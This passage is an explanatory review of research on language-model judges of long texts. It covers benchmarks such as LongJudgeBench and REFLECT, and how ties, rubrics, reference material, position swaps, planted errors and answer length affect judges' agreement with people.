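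The eight judges come from seven models, because Qwen3-32B ran both with and without a reasoning step before its verdict. Each judge worked in four settings: with a plain prompt, with a rubric, with reference material, and with both a rubric and reference material. The reference material could be a reference answer, an expert's report or evidence for the task, so the judges did not always have an answer key to compare against.

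### Ties and scores below 50%

Accuracy in LongJudgeBench is mostly pairwise agreement with people. When a judge scores or ranks texts, Chen and colleagues convert the results into pairs, and a pair counts as correct only if the judge's verdict exactly matches the human one. If the judge gives two reports the same score but people preferred one of them, the judge gets no credit for that pair.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs that all have a human winner. It calls 30 ties and orders 42 of the other 70 correctly. Its accuracy is 42%, although it was right on 60% of the pairs it decided. Counting each tie as half correct would give it 57%. A judge that guessed a winner every time would average 50%, so a judge that declares ties can score below 50% without being worse than guessing.

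This happened on RealDeepResearch, where average accuracy with the plain prompt was only 42%. Kendall's tau-b was positive for all eight judges, at 0.14 to 0.29, which suggests they put more pairs in the right order than the wrong one. Ties probably account for much of the low accuracy. Chen and colleagues also count a judgment as wrong if the prompt is too long for the model or if the model refuses to answer, as some did on questions about criminal law.

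Some low scores do reflect reversed rankings. When GPT-5.2 used a rubric to rank surveys by content, its accuracy was 20% and its tau-b was −0.29.

### Where rubrics help

The table gives average accuracy over the eight judges, calculated from the published results. The bottom row averages the rows above it with equal weight. In the last two columns, that average leaves out creative writing because no suitable reference material exists for it.

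| Task | Plain prompt (%) | Rubric (%) | Reference material (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 55 | 71 | 63 | 70 |
| RealDeepResearch | 42 | 48 | 42 | 47 |
| Survey structure | 55 | 62 | 61 | 49 |
| Survey content | 58 | 49 | 54 | 53 |
| Creative writing | 58 | 58 | – | – |
| Checking a final answer | 55 | 55 | 82 | 78 |
| Medical insight | 52 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 53.3 | 55.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

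The best single configuration, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67.4%.

Rubrics helped most on DeepResearch Bench, where average accuracy rose from 54.8% to 70.8%. They also nearly removed the differences between judges. With the plain prompt, accuracy ranged from 38% for GPT-4o-mini to 64% for Kimi-K2.6, but with a rubric all eight judges scored between 69% and 72%. For reports like these, writing a rubric seems to matter more than choosing the judge model.

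Part of the gain may come from fewer ties, since a score built from several weighted criteria is less likely to match another report's score. Average tau-b on the same reports rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. The two measures are not fully consistent, because an accuracy of 70.8% would imply a tau of at least 0.42 if people never tied two reports. The size of the improvement in ordering is therefore uncertain, but probably smaller than the 16-point gain in accuracy suggests.

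Adding reference material to the rubric made no real difference on these reports. But in the RACE ablation, the anchor report mattered more than any other component, perhaps because RACE has the judge compare each report with the anchor on every criterion.

On surveys, rubrics improved judgments of structure but worsened judgments of content, where the accuracy of all eight judges fell. The text alone shows whether a survey has a clear hierarchy of sections, but judging whether it is accurate and complete also requires knowledge of the literature, which a list of criteria doesn't provide. This explains why a rubric might not help with content, but not why it made judges less accurate. The criteria may have led them to focus on features that were easy to check instead of relying on a better overall impression.

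All eight judges also did slightly worse on medical insight when they had a rubric. The average drop of four points amounts to fewer than four of the 90 comparisons, so it could be noise. The human verdicts on these reviews could also rest on very slight preferences. Eight graduate students marked each pair on a five-point preference scale, and any average above or below the midpoint decided a winner. If seven of them saw no difference and one slightly preferred the first review, the first review won.

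Rewording a rubric does not reliably help. Han and Kim also had a model rewrite each whole rubric for clarity, but detected no change in agreement with people on any of their three datasets.

### References and checkable answers

On the six tasks where every setting was possible, the judge's accuracy averaged 52.6% with the plain prompt and 58.7% with reference material. About three-quarters of that gain comes from VerifyBench, where accuracy rose from 55% to 82%. Without VerifyBench, the average rises only from about 52% to 54%.

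VerifyBench gives the judge a question and a model's answer, and the reference is the correct answer. Chen and colleagues drew their items from a hard subset on which strong models disagreed, so a judge without the reference has to solve difficult problems itself. The reference mostly reduces the task to deciding whether two answers are equivalent. The 27-point gain is therefore weak evidence about reports on open questions, which have no answer key.

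For the other tasks, the reference can only be something like another good text. Giving the judge one raised accuracy by eight points on DeepResearch Bench and six on survey structure, lowered it by four on survey content, and hardly changed it on RealDeepResearch or medical insight.

Judges sometimes did worse with both a rubric and reference material than with either alone. On survey structure, Qwen3-Max scored 80% with the rubric, 82% with reference material and 50% with both. Four surveys together already average about 115,000 tokens, so adding more material may have pushed some prompts past a model's token limit. Such failures count as errors, and the published averages don't separate them from bad judgments.

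Longer reasoning didn't reliably help the judge either. Qwen3-32B averaged about 58% across the four settings without its reasoning step and 53% with it, although the step helped on RealDeepResearch.

### Longer texts and accuracy

Longer texts were harder to judge on only some datasets. Chen and colleagues split each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges with the plain prompt. Accuracy generally fell as texts got longer on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench, accuracy was highest in the second-shortest group. Some judges did better on longer creative writing, and medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

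Even where accuracy declines with length, length may not be the cause. In SurGE, one of the four surveys on each topic comes from a simple baseline system and averages 2,156 tokens, while the other three average between 23,000 and 47,000. The shortest pairs therefore tend to include the baseline survey. If experts usually ranked it last, those pairs would be easy for any judge, and accuracy would fall as pairs got longer even if length had no effect.

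### Swapping the order of two texts

To measure position bias, an evaluator shows the judge the same two texts twice, swapping their order the second time. The judge is consistent if it chooses the same text both times, and contradicts itself if it chooses the first text both times or the second text both times. Chen and colleagues ran this test with the plain prompt on the two datasets that use pairwise judging.

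The middle columns of the table concern creative writing. Accuracy on consistent pairs is calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Inconsistent on creative writing (%) | Accuracy on all pairs (%) | Accuracy on consistent pairs (%) | Inconsistent on medical reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 16.0 | 61.6 | 63.8 | 21.1 |
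| GLM-5.1 | 17.9 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 21.3 | 63.9 | 67.6 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0 | 58.7 | 65.3 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0 | 52.7 | 54.9 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0 | 58.4 | 72.0 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7 | 51.1 | 55.4 | 48.9 |

A judge that chose at random would pick the same position twice on about half of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini's 78.7% therefore shows that it favours one position, while GPT-5.2's 55.6% on 90 pairs of medical reviews could come from random choice alone.

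Inconsistency rates also depend on what counts as inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found rates from 25.3% to 76.2% for three smaller models on 1,120 pairs of answers. It counts a verdict as inconsistent whenever swapping the two answers does not exactly reverse it, so a tie in only one of the two orders would count.

The position a judge prefers can change with the layout of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare pairs of science news summaries in both orders, with the original article placed either before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came last, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the second summary in both orders 3.6 times as often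 as the first. When the article came first, it chose the first summary in both orders 52 times as often as the second.

The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. A judge that picks the first text both times then gives each text one win, so neither gains from its position and the pair works like a tie in a ranking of systems.

Such ties may have little effect on a ranking, because they tend to occur where the texts are close in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six small judges on school texts that teachers had compared for difficulty and on student essays with human scores. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict after a swap 22% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 78%, yet the rankings from their averaged verdicts correlated almost equally with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69). A judge's consistency on pairs that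 people had rated far apart correlated much more strongly with its ranking accuracy (0.90) than its consistency on all pairs did (0.56).

However, averaging leaves close pairs undecided, and developers often care about these pairs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, 62% of the creative writing pairs would end without a winner. Letting the judge declare a tie makes this indecision visible. Zarei and colleagues found that allowing ties and having the judge consider each criterion separately reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. They measured only the judges' self-consistency, not their agreement with people.

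Averaging over both orders also can't correct a preference that stays the same in each. Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge of creative writing, but people agreed with it on only 57% of the pairs where it was consistent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on 72 of its 100 consistent pairs, perhaps because its verdict stayed the same only on the clearer ones. Choosing a judge by consistency alone would have favoured Kimi over both versions of Qwen3-32B, which were more accurate overall.

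The swap test covers only creative writing and medical reviews. Judges in LongJudgeBench score research reports one at a time, so they can't favor a report because of its position, but they can still misread it.

### Two reports that a judge overrated

Chen and colleagues describe two reports that Qwen3-Max scored far higher than people did. The first answers a question about simulating an external electric field in Gaussian, a computational chemistry program. The user was studying a single-atom catalyst and was unsure how the molecule was oriented. The orientation matters because the field's effect can depend on its angle to the molecule.

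The report is about 12,000 tokens long. It explains Gaussian's commands for electric fields, discusses another program called VASP, and covers other general topics, but has only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. The judge gave it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. A heat-wave report would have the same fault if the city asked how to find elderly residents who live alone, and the report described cooling centres at length but barely covered how to find these residents.

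A rubric could prevent this error only if its author recognised that the orientation problem was central to the question and gave it enough weight. Adding more general criteria, such as whether the report explains the software's commands, might raise the score further.

In the second case, a user asked how Anthropic's Streamable HTTP is implemented. Streamable HTTP is a method for exchanging messages between AI applications and outside tools. The report, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly describes a different feature, which sends a model's answer to an application piece by piece as the model writes it. The judge treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37.

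Here, the judge misunderstood the term "Streamable HTTP", so it would probably have accepted the report even if a criterion had named it. The judge needed the official specification, or a search that led to it. For the chemistry report, closer attention to the user's question would have fixed the problem.

The gaps of about 3.4 and 3.5 points are less informative than the errors behind them, since a judge can score every report too high and still rank the reports correctly. The scores of other reports on the same two questions would show whether these errors changed any rankings.

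*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026), a study led by the Allen Institute for AI, tested whether judges can recognise new research ideas, which also requires knowledge of a field. It used ideas from conference papers whose originality reviewers had clearly praised or disputed, and also paired the praised ideas with ones that an older model had produced in a single attempt. On those pairs, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 points when the prompt no longer mentioned that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. The study assumed that the generated ideas were not novel, but a computer science professor who compared 30 pairs without knowing the sources chose the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs that the strongest judge had got wrong. Summaries of related papers helped some judges, by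 up to 16 points, but misled others. One judge had correctly called an idea novel for the way it combined two concepts, but after reading papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients.

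## REFLECT and whether judges notice planted errors

Testing a judge against people works less well when people disagree, as the experts on ScholarQA-CS2 did on nearly half of their pairs. Evaluators can instead create a pair of reports in which one is worse by design. Suppose a heat-wave report correctly gives last summer's death toll as 41, and an evaluator changes the number to 14 in a copy. The copy is worse than the original, even though nobody can say what the ideal report would contain. A judge that scores the copy at least as high has missed the error or ignored it. The report's other faults don't affect the test, because both versions share them.

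REFLECT, a benchmark from May 2026, applies this method to research reports and to the searching and reasoning that lead up to them. Its name stands for "reliable fine-grained LLM judge evaluation via controlled intervention".

Researchers have tested judges with planted errors since at least 2024. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) put wrong facts, altered numbers and faulty calculations into answers. It also made 516 harmless edits to catch judges that deduct points without good reason. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) likewise uses both edits that reverse an answer's meaning and edits that change only its layout. *MAWILE* (2026) specifies how each kind of edit should affect the judge's verdict. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a model rewrites the source passages instead of the answer, so that a previously correct answer no longer matches them.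 A judge that relied on its memory instead of the passages would probably miss the change.

### How REFLECT builds a pair

REFLECT starts with a report, or a record of an agent's work, that has passed a quality check. It changes one passage to introduce a failure, after a check that the passage doesn't already have it, and leaves the rest of the text the same. Two people then see the old and new passages side by side, with a definition of the intended failure, and label the edit valid, invalid or ambiguous.

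The two people's labels had a chance-adjusted agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.86. If chance alone would have made their labels match half the time, a kappa of 0.86 would mean they matched on 93% of the edits. This is good evidence that people can recognise the planted failures consistently. But these two knew where to look and what to look for, so the figure doesn't measure how easily someone reading the whole report would notice a planted failure.

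The benchmark has 200 pairs of reports, with seven kinds of failure in four categories. Each kind has between 26 and 30 pairs.

| Category | Failure | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Incomplete coverage | An explanation of how an investment model combines market data with an investor's views shrinks to a general summary |
| Relevance | Off-topic content | A point about whether Ethiopian universities were ready for online teaching becomes one about the design of learning software |
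| Faithfulness | Wrong citation | Two citation numbers change places |
| Faithfulness | Missing evidence | A list of the development goals that depend on a water target becomes a vague remark that all the goals are connected |
| Faithfulness | Fabrication | "Selenate", a selenium compound used as a fertiliser, becomes "selenite", a different compound |
| Expression | Poor language | "A system … admits" becomes "a system … admit" |
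| Synthesis | Incoherence | Advice about when to use each of two traffic models changes places |

Another 272 pairs concern the process, 140 of them about reasoning and 132 about tool use. In one reasoning pair, an agent has already found results from XENONnT, a dark matter experiment. In the original, it then searches for a second experiment, while in the altered version it searches for XENONnT again. Failures in tool use include choosing the wrong tool, dropping one of the user's constraints from a search, and crediting a claim to a source that doesn't support it.

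### A success rate that counts ties as failures

In the main test, the judge scores the original and the altered version separately and succeeds only if it scores the original higher. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, had the highest success rates on reports (47.5%) and tool use (54.5%). The highest rate on reasoning was 45.7%.

Because equal scores count as failures, much as in LongJudgeBench, 50% is not the chance level. Two invented judges show how much the success rate can hide:

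| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores higher (%) | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Scores are equal (%) | 45.0 | 5.0 |
| Altered version scores higher (%) | 7.5 | 47.5 |
| Success rate under REFLECT's rule (%) | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Right when the scores differ (%) | 86 | 50 |

Judge A misses many errors but rarely prefers the damaged report, while Judge B is guessing.

The chance level depends on how widely a judge spreads its scores. Suppose a judge gives the score *s* with probability *pₛ*, whether or not the report has an error, and scores the two versions independently. The scores are then equal with probability Σ *pₛ*², and the original wins with probability

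(1 − Σ *pₛ*²) / 2.

A judge that picks scores at random from all ten points of a scale would succeed 45% of the time. One that picks at random from only 7, 8 and 9 would succeed 33% of the time, and one that always gives 8 would never succeed. In practice, judges tend to give two nearly identical reports the same score, which lowers the chance level further.

Some of REFLECT's results make sense only if ties are very common. When the open-weight model Qwen3-32B scored whole records of an agent's reasoning, it never scored an original higher than its altered version. Random variation alone would have made some originals score higher, so nearly all the scores must have been equal or unusable.

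A tie between a report and its altered copy isn't always bad judgment. A careful teacher marking out of ten would probably give the same mark to two long reports that differ only in "admits" and "admit". REFLECT therefore measures a judge's sensitivity to small faults, and a coarse scale can hide some of that sensitivity.

Comparing the two versions directly lets a judge express a preference too small to change a whole-number score. REFLECT's most accurate configurations were pairwise and had the judge write out its reasoning, but they cost more. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect of switching from scores to direct comparison on 7,000 pairs of chat answers. GPT-5 could score each answer from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values.

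| GPT-5's method | Ties (%) | Right when it chose (%) | Success rate if ties count as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8 | 75.2 | about 30 |
| Direct comparison | 3.9 | 81.1 | about 78 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. By REFLECT's rule, GPT-5 looks poor when it scores answers separately and good when it compares them directly. When its separate scores tied but the reference labels marked one answer as better, GPT-5 picked that answer 78.5% of the time in direct comparison, so it could often tell which answer was better even though its separate scores didn't show it.

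The gain on REFLECT could be quite different, because two chat answers usually differ in many ways, while the two reports in a REFLECT pair differ in one passage. Direct comparison also makes a planted error easier to find, since the judge only has to spot the difference between the two texts and decide which version is right. Separate scoring is closer to evaluating a new report, where there is no clean copy to compare it with, though its results are harder to interpret.

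### Judging one section at a time

A judge can read the whole report and score it once, or score it section by section. REFLECT compares the two methods using four judges, with and without a rubric. With the rubric, a judge scores several dimensions instead of giving a single overall score from 1 to 10. The table gives success rates on report pairs.

| Judge | Whole report, no rubric (%) | By section, no rubric (%) | Whole report, rubric (%) | By section, rubric (%) |
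|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 25.4 | 14.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 | 37.6 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0 | 34.8 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5 | 23.2 | 32.5 | 56.9 |

Judging section by section helped in every case. With a rubric, it raised GPT-5.4's score from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. Without a rubric, GPT-5.4 gained less than three points, so most of the benefit for that judge came from combining section-by-section judging with a rubric.

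Rubrics improved every judge's results on reports, probably partly because they lead to fewer ties, as with the rubrics in LongJudgeBench. The average of four scores from 1 to 5, for instance, can take 17 values, while a single score from 1 to 10 can take only ten. A judge may also be more likely to notice a wrong citation when it has to score factual accuracy separately.

Rubrics were much less useful for judging an agent's process. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 56.4% of pairs and Gemini on 55.7% when scoring one step at a time without a rubric, and adding one changed each result by less than a percentage point. With a rubric, Qwen3-32B fell from 34.3% to 21.4%. REFLECT suggests that weaker judges struggle to follow a long record and calibrate several scores at once.

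Asking a judge to write a short analysis before scoring also had mixed effects. It made rubrics more helpful mainly for the stronger judges, and mainly on reports.

The better method also depends on the type of failure. Reading by section worked better for missing evidence, poor language and incomplete coverage, while reading the whole text worked better for off-topic content and for "shallow reflection", where an agent summarises its findings without noticing what it still needs to look up. For example, a paragraph about learning software may read well on its own and seem off-topic only alongside the rest of a report about how universities are run.

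Judging by section probably helps with incomplete coverage because REFLECT creates this failure by thinning out one passage. Natural omissions can be much larger. REFLECT describes a real report that was supposed to explain how countries in Europe, Asia and the Americas became developed after the Second World War. The report analysed West Germany and Japan in depth but mentioned the Americas only briefly. A judge that scores each section separately could give them all high marks and never notice that a region was barely covered. It would be just as likely to miss a contradiction between two sections that are each convincing.

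The section scores may also overstate how well the method would work on a new report. In the process test, the judge sees the earlier steps and then the one step that may contain the edit, so it doesn't have to find the step itself. An evaluator with a 30-section report wouldn't be told which section to check. If one section's score drops by a point, the average over 30 sections drops by only 0.03, which ordinary variation in the other scores could easily hide. Flagging the lowest-scoring sections would avoid this problem but add false alarms, which REFLECT's success rates don't measure.

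### Picking the best of several versions

Developers often use best-of-*n* selection, where a system writes several reports and they keep the one that a judge scores highest. REFLECT tests judges on this task by grouping each original with four to seven altered versions. The judge succeeds only if it gives the original the highest score, with no tie. Judges succeeded less often than on single pairs. Their success rates fell most for records of an agent's process, where they have to compare several long texts, and less for finished reports.

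Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the original must beat every altered version instead of just one. If a judge had a 55% chance of scoring the original higher in each pair and the outcomes were independent, the original would beat all four altered versions only 9% of the time (0.55⁴). The outcomes are not independent, since they all depend on the same score for the original, so the true rate should be higher. A random pick is also less likely to be the original in a larger group, with a 20% chance among five versions and 12.5% among eight.

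A simple success rate also treats every wrong choice alike. Choosing the report with "admit" would hardly matter to the city, while choosing the one with the wrong death toll might. Landesberg uses a measure called recovery, which accounts for the quality of the chosen answer:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice).

Each term is an average quality. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Choosing at random gives an average quality of about 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same score can only choose at random, so its recovery is 0%, while one that always picks the best answer has a recovery of 100%.

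Landesberg tested GPT-5 on 5,000 chat prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But it chose the best answer only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice, and its recovery was 21.0%. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. GPT-5's scores reflected which prompts tended to get good answers, but this doesn't help to choose among four answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27.

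On a sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to 69.4% with GPT-5.2. These figures depend on the dataset's reference scores, which Landesberg treats as a proxy for true quality.

Direct comparison does not reliably solve the problem when there are more than two candidates. In an exploratory analysis with incomplete data, it raised recovery among four answers from 20.7% to 51.3%. In a stricter test that compared every pair and accounted for cost, it did worse than scoring each answer separately.

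### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Some natural failures are far easier to see than REFLECT's edits. The developers found a report on Canada's policy on autonomous weapons that began sensibly but later broke down into long strings of repeated words. A judge that overlooks "admit" might still catch this kind of failure, so a judge that scores below 50% on REFLECT does not necessarily miss half of all serious failures.

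Some natural errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. REFLECT changes one passage and leaves the rest alone, so the planted error may contradict something elsewhere in the report. A system that misunderstands a source can repeat the same mistake in every section. For example, the LongJudgeBench report on Streamable HTTP mostly described the wrong feature, and the judge still rated it highly.

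The average success rate also depends on which errors the evaluators choose to plant. *ReFACT* (2025) tested older models on scientific text and found that they had particular trouble locating an error when one name or technical term had replaced another, such as "selenite" for "selenate". Negated statements seemed easier to catch. In *C2-Faith* (2026), a model replaced one step of a correct chain of reasoning with a plausible but illogical one, and all three judges caught 79.8% of these changes. A benchmark with more errors of that sort would make judges look much more capable.

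People also miss planted errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) planted errors in sentences from deep research reports and hid these among ordinary claims. They based the errors on failures they had seen in real models, such as overgeneralising a finding or reversing cause and effect. Specialists with PhD-level training then checked claims from reports in their own fields, and were right on only 60.8% of the hidden test claims.

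That is lower than it sounds, because four-fifths of the test claims were unsupported, so labelling every claim "unsupported" would have scored 80%. The specialists must have missed at least 24% of the planted errors, and that minimum assumes they also wrongly rejected every supported claim. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed evidence from AI agents that disagreed with the existing labels. These figures aren't comparable with REFLECT's, because the specialists judged single claims and didn't score a second version. But they suggest that many subtle errors are hard for anyone to find without looking things up.

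Natural errors are common enough to use in tests too. In *DeepFact*'s benchmark, 27.0% of claims were unsupported without any editing. The researchers deliberately sampled important and risky claims, so the rate for all claims is probably lower. Natural errors avoid the artificiality of planted ones, but someone has to find and verify them, which can take hours per claim.

REFLECT describes its benchmark as a complement to human audits of natural errors. It acknowledges that its categories can't cover every failure, especially those specific to one field, and that developers could tune judges to its known error patterns. It also warns that success on controlled edits alone doesn't justify relying on a judge in areas such as medicine or law.

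Two natural reports usually differ in many ways at once, which planted-error tests are designed to avoid. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) examined the mistakes that three judges made on unedited reports. Well over half were of one kind, where the judge didn't respond to what rubrics based on reference material reward. All three judges made this kind of mistake at about the same rate, so combining them would probably not correct it. A "mistake" here is a disagreement with the rubric, which could itself be wrong. Still, a judge that notices every altered death toll may be unable to choose reliably between a heat-wave plan based on cooling centres and one based on tree cover.

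## Experiments on what sways a judge besides quality

Even a judge that reads a report correctly can give weight to things that shouldn't count, such as the report's length, the model that wrote it, or a label naming its author. These influences are hard to demonstrate because length and authorship usually correlate with real differences in quality.

### Length and coverage

As with the ResearchRubrics scores, longer reports may do better because they cover more, so a raw correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias.

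The correlation between answer length and score can mislead. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade all the answers with a rubric. Among answers to the same question, the median rank correlation between length and score ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 across judges. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna both averaged about 87% of full marks, although Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long (about 520 characters against 230). With more reasoning effort, Luna's average rose from 79% to 93%, while the length of its answers hardly changed.

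Lin concludes that judges rewarded answers for meeting more of the criteria, which also made them longer. This is plausible, but the averages would also be equal if Luna's answers were better and the judges gave Sonnet's a bonus for length. No human marker graded the answers, so the experiment can't rule this out.

Comparing judges with people on the same texts is a better test. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated ratings of short written requests, with a length bias built into the judges' scores. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the judges' scores. The tutorial's checks of agreement and reliability didn't reveal the bias. Regressing the gap between the judges' and the human scores on length revealed it, and estimated it at 0.23 points per standard deviation of length (about nine words). This method measures only how much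 more a judge rewards length than people do, so it would miss a bias that people share.

*MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for automated peer review, found a similar gap on real long documents. Models gave longer manuscripts higher average scores, a pattern that didn't match human reviewers' scores.

### Ratings of verbosity

In a comparison of 25 language models, judge models seemed much more sensitive to length than people were. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 100 responses from each model. Three judge models rated all the responses on qualities that included verbosity, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Across the 25 models, average word count correlated at 0.87 with the judges' average verbosity ratings and at 0.44 with the human ratings.

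The judges rated how wordy the responses were, not how good they were. The 0.87 means that their ratings came close to a word count. It isn't evidence that judges prefer longer text, since a judge could call a response wordy and mark it down for that.

Much of the gap between 0.87 and 0.44 may also be noise in the human ratings. Contreras estimates the reliability of the human verbosity averages at only 0.31, since most of them rest on a few dozen ratings. Noise lowers a correlation by a factor of the square root of the reliability, so without it the human figure would be about

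0.44 / √0.31 = 0.79.

That is close to the judges' 0.87, but the estimate is very uncertain because the 95% interval for the 0.44 runs from 0.08 to 0.73.

### Predicting preferences at equal length

The best-known correction for length comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a chat model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, and the judge preferred the model's concise answers to its ordinary ones 22.9% of the time. When they asked for as much detail as possible, the rate was 64.3%.

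Their correction fits a regression to the judge's preferences. In simplified notation, the probability that the judge prefers the tested system is

*P* = logistic(*m* + *b* tanh(*d*/*σ*) + *q*),

where logistic(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Here *m* is the system's general advantage over the baseline, *d* is how much longer its answer is, and *σ* is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient *b* measures the effect of length, and the tanh function makes each extra word count for less as the difference grows. The last term, *q*, allows the advantage to vary with the instruction's difficulty. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. The result is the length-controlled preference rate.

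Here is an invented example of a simpler version, without *q* or tanh. Suppose a judge compares reports by North and South on 200 questions. On half, North's report is 1,000 words longer and the judge prefers it 60% of the time. On the other half, it is 3,000 words longer and the judge prefers it 75% of the time. North's raw preference rate is therefore 67.5%.

| North's extra words | Preference for North (%) | Odds |
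|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 75 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 0 (predicted) | 51.5 | 1.06 |

An extra 2,000 words doubles the odds, so each 1,000 words multiplies them by √2, or 1.41. Removing the last 1,000 words therefore lowers the odds from 1.5 to 1.06. That is a length-controlled rate of 51.5%, so North's lead almost disappears.

This result is right if North's extra words were padding. But they might have explained which districts had the most deaths and what each measure would cost, and experts might have preferred North's reports as often as the judge did. The regression would still give 51.5%, because it uses only lengths and preferences. The correction would then remove real quality, since North couldn't have fit this material into a report as short as South's. The regression in this example also has to predict preferences between reports of equal length, although no pair in the data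 had equal lengths.

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes evaluators want to compare answers as if they were equally long. This assumption suits chat, where a concise answer is often as good as a long one, but it is harder to defend for research reports, where covering the subject is part of the task.

The correction worked well for chat. GPT-4 Turbo's rates with the concise and detailed instructions moved to 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction didn't remove the effect of length completely. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's length-controlled rate from 23% to 29% just by changing the target length of its answers.

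Developers can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut all but a system's best answers to a few characters. The regression then attributed the system's losses to short answers, and its win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%.

### Adding and removing text

An experiment can change length while keeping the content almost fixed, which avoids the need for a regression. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used filler to make 50 short answers about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call the two versions a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

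| Judge | Bias towards longer answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the two negative scores could be due to chance. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut one answer short, so the longer one was more complete. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Judges differ in how they treat filler, so a length correction fitted to one judge may not suit another.

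The closest equivalent for long reports is the padding test in RubricAtlas, the benchmark based on analysts' financial reports. In its main results, the DeepSeek judge tended to score a report about 3.1 points higher out of 100 when it was 40% longer than another. When Wang and colleagues made reports 40% longer by repeating paragraphs, the score rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −1.3 to 2.5). Adding irrelevant text raised it by 1.1 points (−0.9 to 3.2). Most of the advantage that longer reports ordinarily have with this judge therefore seems to come from their content.

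Wang and colleagues didn't test on-topic filler. A heat-wave report could include several pages of general remarks about the dangers of hot weather, which would be harder to recognise as padding than a passage about an unrelated industry.

They also corrected their ranking for length in two ways. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first when they adjusted for length with a regression, but when they compared only reports of similar length, its win rate was 52% and GLM-5.3's was 60%. The choice of correction can therefore decide which system leads when the top systems are close.

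Other long-report benchmarks show little sign of a large length effect. In DEER, whose judge uses experts' guidance for each task, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between length and average quality score across 800 reports. That doesn't rule out bias, because a judge's bonus for length could cancel out a real tendency for longer reports to be worse. *DeepResearch RewardBench* attributed 7.7% of judges' errors on research reports to mistaking length, formatting or surface organisation for good content.

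### Separating self-preference from better writing

GPT-5.5 may prefer its own reports to a weaker model's because they are better. Testing for self-preference therefore requires an independent measure of the reports' quality and a measure of how generously the judge scores in general.

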